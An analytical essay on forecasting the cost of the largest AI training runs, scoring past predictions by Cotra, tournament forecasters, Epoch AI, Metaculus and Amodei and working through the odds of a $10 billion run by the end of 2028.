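The rates also vary with subject matter. Many platform questions are about whether something will interrupt the normal course of events, such as one in the Metaculus tournament on whether Harvard would lose its tax-exempt status within weeks. The safe answer to such questions is No. The record training cost, by contrast, can't fall and has a long history of rising.

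The data questions are a closer match because they ask whether a number will be higher on a future date than it is now. For US economic statistics, the answer was Yes 57% of the time. But only about 8 of the 36 statistical series had a strong trend, so this rate mixes growing quantities with ones that rise and fall. Any increase also counts as a Yes, whereas a $1 billion run requires the record to double. A rate for growing quantities and thresholds well above the current value would be more useful, and the nearest substitute is the table of doubling times above.

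ForecastBench included 40 questions on whether the temperature at various French weather stations would be higher on a later date, and 88% resolved Yes. Temperatures at these stations have an average pairwise correlation of 0.93, so the questions contain far less information than 40 independent ones would. Questions about training costs have the same weakness, because a single model from OpenAI or xAI can settle all of them.

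If a forecaster knows only that the question requires an announcement within a few months, 12% is a reasonable starting probability for a recorded threshold crossing. A forecaster who also knows the current record, the growth rate and the disclosure lag has better evidence and should give the general 12% rate very little weight.

### What forecasters predicted

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when developers could afford to train AI capable of transforming the economy. She assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars, or about $1.2 billion in 2023 dollars. Her estimate was 2.4 times too high, judging by Grok 4's amortized cost of $490 million.

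Cotra, however, forecast cost at rental prices rather than amortized cost. She used a price of about $1 an hour for an older Nvidia chip, according to Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with other forecasts. The two measures can differ widely. Cotra's figures imply a cost of about $1 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, while Epoch's table lists $100,000. If Grok 4 would have cost twice its amortized cost at cloud prices, it cost about $1 billion by Cotra's measure, and her forecast was nearly right. Her forecast also explicitly covered any completed run, published or not, so an unknown run could make it more accurate than it looks.

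Her forecasts for the intermediate years were less accurate. She projected that the record cost would reach $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021, but Epoch's table still shows a record of $4 million at the end of 2021. By 2022 she thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely than she had before.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people who had done extremely well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on threats to humanity's survival or on related subjects. In Question 46, they forecast how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, Hadshar gives a median of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. The superforecasters' 90% interval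 ran from about $10 million to $70 million.

Participants explained in writing why their forecasts were so low. One team thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of training text, and one expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. Those who argued for higher forecasts said that rich companies were competing hard and that governments might fund a huge project. The experts started with higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion.

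OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. The run cost $40 million, already more than the superforecasters expected any run to cost by the end of 2024. None of them could have known this, which shows how the disclosure lag can make a forecast start from too low a cost.

The longer-range forecasts have been much less accurate. In the tournament, the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' forecasts imply 6% to 20%. Even at 20% a year, $60 million in 2024 would grow to only about $175 million by 2030. Grok 4 cost far more than that in 2025 on any measure. Epoch's 2023 model was also too cautious. Its 80% interval for growth was 34% to 91% a year, but the record cost grew by about 200% a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

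In February 2023, Epoch AI's best guess was that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $380 million, which was within a factor of 1.3 of Grok 4's amortized cost. The same study's slow trend for large-scale systems reached only $80 million by 2030 and proved too low within three years, so in this case the researchers' judgment was more accurate than their regression.

In April 2024 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune that costs were roughly tripling every year, because computation was growing fourfold a year and each dollar bought 1.3 times as much as the year before. Tripling from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $510 million in July 2025, almost exactly what Grok 4 cost. But that match depends on the date. The same trend gives about $180 million for July 2024, when the table's record was $50 million, and $2.4 billion for early December 2026, when the record was still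 $500 million.

Metaculus forecasters gave a median estimate of $128 million for the most expensive training run of 2023, with half of the probability between $60 million and $214 million. The question resolved at $178 million. Only 17 people made forecasts. The question opened in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release and two months after Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so forecasters mainly had to estimate how much more it had cost and whether a bigger run would finish by December.

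The width of that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 orders of magnitude, even though the year was half over and GPT-4, its most famous model, was already out. Much of this uncertainty must have been about what GPT-4 had cost and which costs would count, and thinking more about growth rates would not have reduced that part.

Dario Amodei said that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. That looks badly wrong on amortized cost, since the most expensive model of that year in Epoch's table, Llama 3.1-405B, cost $50 million. Even at cloud prices, it cost only $170 million. But if Amodei meant the cost of buying the hardware, his forecast fits Llama well, because its chips would have cost about $1 billion if the ratio of hardware price to amortized cost was the same as GPT-4's. Amodei knew more about the industry's plans than almost any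 other forecaster, but "close to" and "spend" can be interpreted in very different ways.

In mid-December 2024, the Manifold market *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* had 70 traders and gave a 73% chance to none, up from 60% in September. It gave 16% to one or two and 11% to three or more. With two weeks left, very little of the 27% chance of at least one run can have come from runs that had yet to finish. Traders were allowing for undisclosed runs, a generous reading of the market's broad definition of cost, or both. Some may not have bothered to update old play-money bets.

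Published cost estimates for final training runs suggest that none exceeded the threshold. If so, the market did well, with a Brier score of 0.11. This score adds up the squared errors over all the answers, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. But if "hardware costs" in the rules means the purchase price, Llama counts and the correct answer is one. The market's score would then be 1.25, worse than the 0.8 from giving each of the five answers an equal chance.

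### Scores under different measures

The next table shows how many times too high or too low each point forecast was. The outcomes on amortized cost are $40 million for 2023, $50 million by the end of 2024 and $490 million for 2025. At cloud prices, they are $192 million for 2023 (Gemini Ultra, still the record at the end of 2024) and about $1 billion for 2025, calculated as twice Grok 4's amortized cost. Amodei was talking about a run in 2024 itself, so the cloud-price outcome for his forecast is Llama's $170 million.

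| Forecast | Predicted cost | Amortized cost | Cloud prices | Amortized cost, if GPT-4.5 counts for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1.2 billion | 2.4× too high | 1.2× too high | no change |
| Superforecasters, by end of 2024 | $35 million | 1.4× too low | 5.5× too low | 14× too low |
| Tournament experts, by end of 2024 | $60 million | 1.2× too high | 3.2× too low | 8× too low |
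| Epoch AI, for 2025 | $380 million | 1.3× too low | 2.6× too low | no change |
| Metaculus median, for 2023 | $128 million | 3.2× too high | 1.5× too low | no change |
| Amodei, for 2024 | about $1 billion | 20× too high | 6× too high | 2× too high |

Measured against published amortized costs, the tournament's forecasts for 2024 were very accurate, despite their reputation for being absurdly low, and the experts came closest of all the groups in the table. Measured at cloud prices, the outcome lies well outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. The Metaculus forecast was too high on amortized costs but too low at cloud prices.

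The last column depends on whether GPT-4.5's training run ended in 2024. OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025. Under the usual assumption that training ends 60 days before release, the run finished on 29 December 2024 and counts for that year. If it ended a week later, it doesn't. GPT-4.5 cost nearly as much as Grok 4, so if it counts, the superforecasters were off by a factor of 14 and Amodei by a factor of 2. If it doesn't, they were off by factors of 1.4 and 20, respectively. A question that goes by the publication date would exclude GPT-4.5 from 2024 in either case.

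This evidence does not justify ranking the forecasters. The outcomes of all six forecasts depend on only five models, and some forecasters had far more time or information than others. Amodei's claim and the tournament's low numbers are also well known partly because they seemed extreme, and many less extreme guesses from the same years have probably been forgotten.

The Forecasting Research Institute's larger sample helps a little with the question of bias. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 tournament questions that have resolved so far. On four measures of AI progress, including the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. But the same people were too optimistic about green technology, so their record doesn't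 support always forecasting faster growth than the experts do. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were more than thirty times too high. Epoch AI found that a later survey's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly about right.

FRI also compared participants with two simple methods, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The group's median did better than individuals, but no better than extending the trend. For the 2024 training cost, assuming no change would have meant forecasting $4 million, the record in Epoch's table when the tournament closed. That is one-twelfth of the amortized outcome. Growth of 2.4 times a year from that level gives $27 million, slightly worse than the superforecasters' $35 million. This comparison overstates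 how well the trend method would have done, since nobody had calculated that growth rate in 2022.

Past errors can also be used to check the spread in the extrapolation formula. In orders of magnitude, the six errors have a root mean square (a typical size that gives large errors extra weight) of 0.60 on amortized cost and 0.52 at cloud prices. The formula's total spread for a forecast 18 months ahead was 0.53, which looks about right, or slightly too narrow. Amodei's forecast accounts for most of the amortized figure, which falls to 0.30 without it. Forecasters might keep their typical error below 0.5 if they specify which measure of cost they are using. Otherwise, even with a good estimate of how fast costs are growing, they can expect to be wrong by a factor of three or more about a third of the time.

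## A worked forecast: a $10 billion training run by the end of 2028

To illustrate the method, this section forecasts, as of early December 2026, whether a $10 billion training run will happen by the end of 2028. Several of its inputs are guesses, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

The question needs a precise wording:

**Will a developer release an AI model by 31 December 2028 whose final training run had an amortized cost of more than $10 billion?** *The cost is in dollars of the day, without adjustment for inflation. The resolver accepts evidence published by 31 December 2029.*

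The developer has to release the model by the deadline, so a run that ends in November 2028 could easily be too late. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run probably ended in September 2024, five months before OpenAI released the model. A qualifying run should therefore end by about September 2028.

### Extending the trend

Grok 4 came out 3.48 years before the deadline and cost about $500 million to train, in 2023 dollars. If prices rise by 3% a year, one 2023 dollar equals $1.16 in 2028 dollars. The probabilities in the table come from the crossing formula, with the same spreads as before: 0.34 for the starting level, 0.10 a year for the growth rate and one year for timing.

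| Starting point | Growth a year | Projection, 2023 dollars | Projection, 2028 dollars | Chance of exceeding $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.0× | $5.6 billion | $6.5 billion | 37% |
| Grok 4 | 2.4× | $10.5 billion | $12.2 billion | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 2.9× | $20 billion | $24 billion | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 3.5× | $39 billion | $45 billion | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 2.4× | $6.4 billion | $7.4 billion | 43% |

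The 56% is probably too high. Published records have averaged about a third of the value on a trend line like this one, and using a third of the $12.2 billion projection lowers the probability to 26%. Runs will also stop getting longer at some point. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach its economic limit around May 2027. If the growth stops then and nothing replaces it, the projection falls to about $7 billion and the probability to 41%, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

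A forecaster in December 2026 also knows that 17 months have passed without a new record in Epoch AI's table. If the record is still $500 million and grows 2.4-fold a year from now on, it will reach $3.6 billion by the deadline, and the probability of a $10 billion run is 21%. But GPT-6 Astra may have cost more than $500 million. If OpenAI trained it on 200,000 chips for 105 days at Grok 4's price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $1 billion. The same growth from its release gives a record of about $8 billion by the deadline and raises the probability to 44%. Much of the uncertainty about 2028 therefore comes from not knowing how much finished runs cost.

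### Budgets for 2027 and 2028

OpenAI's projections from early 2026 put spending on model training at $32 billion in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder. The 2026 figure is 64% of the $50 billion that Greg Brockman gave for all computing that year. If training spending grows by a constant percentage each year after 2027 to reach the $440 billion total, it will be about $85 billion in 2028.

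OpenAI has since raised its plans. Its July total is about 43% above its February target, though the later figure may include more kinds of infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) puts 2027 revenue at $105 billion and cash burn at $40 billion, which together imply spending of about $145 billion, compared with $119 billion in the early-2026 projections. If training keeps its share of the larger total, its 2028 budget is a little over $100 billion.

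*OpenAI, Anthropic Forecast $121B Compute Burn, Revealing AI's True Cost* (Smith), a largely machine-written account of a Wall Street Journal report, gives a lower estimate. It puts OpenAI's total spending on computing in 2028 at $121 billion, two-thirds of which would be about $80 billion. For the year to September 2028, when a qualifying run would have to take place, $90 billion is a reasonable middle value, but it could be far off. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 is roughly 80% higher than an earlier figure.

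Anthropic's contracts suggest a budget of similar size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The amount due between those dates averages about $117 billion a year over 39 months. If two-thirds of that goes to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of 2026, the budget for them would be $78 billion a year. Anthropic could spend more, because Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario. It could spend less by cancelling the SpaceX contract, which Tom's Hardware puts at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

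Google and Meta don't publish separate budgets for their AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had about two-thirds as much. The example therefore assumes that these three companies will have similar budgets in 2028. It leaves out Meta and SpaceX's xAI, which had less computing power, and this omission makes the estimate slightly too low.

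### The share for one run

GPT-4.5's final run took about 8% of OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024, and all of OpenAI's final runs together took about 10%. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's figure is about 12% without its video models. An 8% share for one large model is therefore plausible, but the evidence comes from three companies, only one of which was at the frontier.

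If OpenAI spent 8% of its $90 billion budget on the run, it would pay $7.2 billion in rent, but the question is about amortized cost. Rent has averaged twice the amortized cost, though the two were close to equal for Grok 4. If rent is 1.5 times the amortized cost, the run's amortized cost is $4.8 billion. At that ratio, a run with an amortized cost of $10 billion would take 17% of the budget, twice the share in 2024.

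OpenAI has an 18% chance of reaching $10 billion, assuming a standard deviation of 0.35 orders of magnitude for the budget, share and price ratio combined. For three companies with that same chance, the probability that at least one reaches $10 billion is 45% if they decide independently and 18% if either all of them reach it or none do.

The budgets are most useful for ruling out the highest figures in the trend table. Growth of 3.5 times a year would mean a $45 billion run, which is half of OpenAI's research computing budget even before allowing for the difference between rent and amortized cost. Budgets could not easily grow faster to make room for such a run, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

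### Whether the clusters will exist

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers takes about $30 billion of computing hardware, plus $14 billion for buildings and other costs. Hardware loses about 32% of its starting value in a year of use, and electricity adds about $0.6 billion, so running a gigawatt for a year has an amortized cost of roughly $10 billion. A more recent Epoch AI model gives $8.5 billion a year, including buildings and the cost of capital. That rises to $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

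A $10 billion run therefore needs about one gigawatt-year, which could be 1.3 gigawatts for nine months or 3.7 gigawatts for 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites had close to 1 gigawatt in November 2026. If the trend holds, the largest will have about 2.6 gigawatts in January 2028 and 3.7 in June. A nine-month run starting in January would need half of the largest site's capacity, while a 100-day run starting in June would need all of it.

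Companies' individual plans make a $10 billion run by the end of 2028 look less likely than the trend does. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's large site in Louisiana, to open in January 2028, just in time for a nine-month run. The $34.5 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced for Anthropic's chips pays for a little over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Running all of them for nine months would have an amortized cost of about $8.7 billion, including electricity, which is below the $10 billion threshold. The data centers for these chips are spread over five sites, the largest with 430 megawatts, so Anthropic would have to train across several sites or use other capacity.

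Enough hardware should exist for a $10 billion run if a developer is willing to use it this way. The cluster evidence doesn't change the probability much, but it makes a long run more likely than a short one.

### Pauses, and a first answer

The trend gives probabilities from 21% to 56%, and the budgets give 18% to 45%. A forecaster could defend most numbers in the overlap, from 21% to 45%. The example uses 32%, a little below the middle, because the highest trend estimates don't account for the past 17 months.

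A slowdown would reduce this probability. New frontier models kept appearing after the training pauses of September 2026, and Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 by 17 November. This is weak evidence that training has returned to normal, because the developers may have finished both models before the pauses. EconoTimes reported in November that a group of California nonprofits was asking a court to bar five developer groups from developing or deploying more capable systems. If there is a one-in-five chance that all leading developers lose six months before the deadline, and such a pause would cut the probability by about ten percentage points, the probability falls from 32% to 30%.

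That estimate is for a run actually costing more than $10 billion. It corresponds to a bell curve centred on $4.8 billion with a spread of 0.62 orders of magnitude. The centre happens to match the budget-based figure for a single run at OpenAI.

### From an actual crossing to a Yes

The chance that a cost figure appears in time depends on when the run crosses the threshold. Because costs are rising, the example assigns 55% of the probability of a crossing to the second half of 2028, 30% to the first half and 15% to 2027. With a median lag of nine months from the end of training, the lag formula gives a 79% chance that the figure will appear by the end of 2029, if it ever appears.

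Many runs will never get such a figure. Of the five models since GPT-4 that set the cost record or probably came close, Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra still have no amortized cost from Epoch AI, and GPT-4.5 has only a rough one. The example therefore uses a 50% chance that a qualifying run never gets a usable figure, up from 30% in the earlier illustration. The chance that a usable figure appears in time is then 0.79 × 0.5, or 39%. This may be too pessimistic, because a $10 billion run would attract more attention than any model so far.

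A cost estimate can also fall on the wrong side of the threshold. With an error of 0.34 orders of magnitude, about four-fifths of runs that truly cost more than $10 billion would get an estimate above $10 billion. If the resolver accepts nine out of ten of those estimates, such a run has a 71% chance of getting an accepted estimate above the threshold.

$$0.30 \times 0.39 \times 0.71 \approx 0.08$$

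Overestimates raise the probability of a Yes, because a run that cost $7 billion could be recorded as costing more than $10 billion. On the same assumptions, such cases add about three percentage points, so the forecast for a recorded crossing is 11%.

A reasonable range for the probability that the question resolves yes is roughly 5% to 25%. This range combines three 90% intervals, assuming their errors are independent: 15% to 50% for the actual crossing, 24% to 55% for disclosure, and 60% to 85% for acceptance.

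### Comparison with the base rate

To reach $10 billion by the end of 2028, the record cost must rise about seventeenfold from Grok 4's level within 42 months. Five of the earlier record-setting runs in the table are at least 42 months old. The record rose that much within 42 months of GNMT and GPT-3.5, but not of AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five or GPT-4. That is 40% of cases, somewhat above the forecast's 30%, though GNMT only just qualifies, with a twentyfold rise.

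But 17 of the 42 months have already passed, leaving 25. No record in the table has risen seventeenfold in 25 months. If the true record is now $1 billion, it needs to rise a little over ninefold, and the record rose at least that much in about 43% of the table's 25-month periods. The base rate is therefore anywhere from close to zero to over 40%, depending on how much the largest run of 2026 cost. The 30% figure is within that range, but a range this wide does little to support it.

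The 11% probability of a recorded crossing is almost the same as the 12% of forecasting-platform questions in ForecastBench that resolved Yes. This is a coincidence, since most of those questions have nothing to do with training costs.

### How the answer depends on the inputs

Each row changes only the input it names. The rows for cost measure and growth rate move the whole curve of possible costs.

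| Change | Actual crossing | Recorded crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 11% |
| Cloud-price cost, at twice amortized cost | 49% | 17% |
| Development cost, at four times amortized cost | 67% | 23% |
| 2023 dollars instead of dollars of the day | 27% | 10% |
| Growth of 2.0× a year | 15% | 7% |
| Growth of 2.9× a year | 48% | 17% |
| Growth of 3.5× a year | 63% | 22% |
| 30% of runs never get a usable figure | 30% | 16% |
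| 70% of runs never get a usable figure | 30% | 7% |
| No evidence accepted after 2028 | 30% | 7% |
| Evidence accepted for two more years | 30% | 13% |

The growth rate matters most. Varying it moves the probability of an actual crossing from 15% to 63%, and no other uncertain input changes the probability of a recorded crossing as much. The choice of cost measure has an effect of similar size, but the question's author makes that choice in advance. If the author chose acquisition cost, there would be little left to forecast, because the computing hardware for a single gigawatt already costs about $30 billion.

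The growth rate in this forecast covers the whole period since July 2025, so a forecaster can learn about it before 2028. A good estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training cost would remove much of the uncertainty about the rate now.

### What should change the forecast

The sizes below come from the same curve, except in the first two rows, where the trend restarts from the new information. Several of the observations overlap, so their effects shouldn't be added together.

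| Observation | Actual crossing | Recorded crossing |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027, a credible estimate puts a released model's amortized cost at $3 billion | 55% | 19% |
| At the end of 2027, good evidence shows that no run has cost more than $1 billion | 12% | 6% |
| Leading developers turn out to spend twice the 2024 share of research computing on their largest run | 49% | 17% |
| That share halves, or research computing budgets for 2028 come in at half the planned level | 16% | 7% |
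| All leading developers stop large runs for six months | 20% | 8% |
| The stop lasts a year, whether by agreement, law or court order | 13% | 6% |
| During 2027, Epoch AI or another group publishes costs for most of the largest models of 2026 | 30% | 16% |
| At the end of 2027, the largest models of 2026 still have no published costs | 30% | 7% |

An empty cost table would not count as good evidence for the second row. It belongs in the last one.

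Forecasters will probably overreact to some news. A new total for OpenAI's spending through 2030 would include the cost of serving customers and spending after the deadline, and a 20% change in the 2028 research budget would change the probability that a run actually crosses $10 billion by only about five percentage points. An announcement of a larger data center matters if the site will open by mid-2028 and the developer intends to train on it. A chief executive's remark about a "$10 billion model" should raise the forecast only a little unless it comes with a count of chip-hours.
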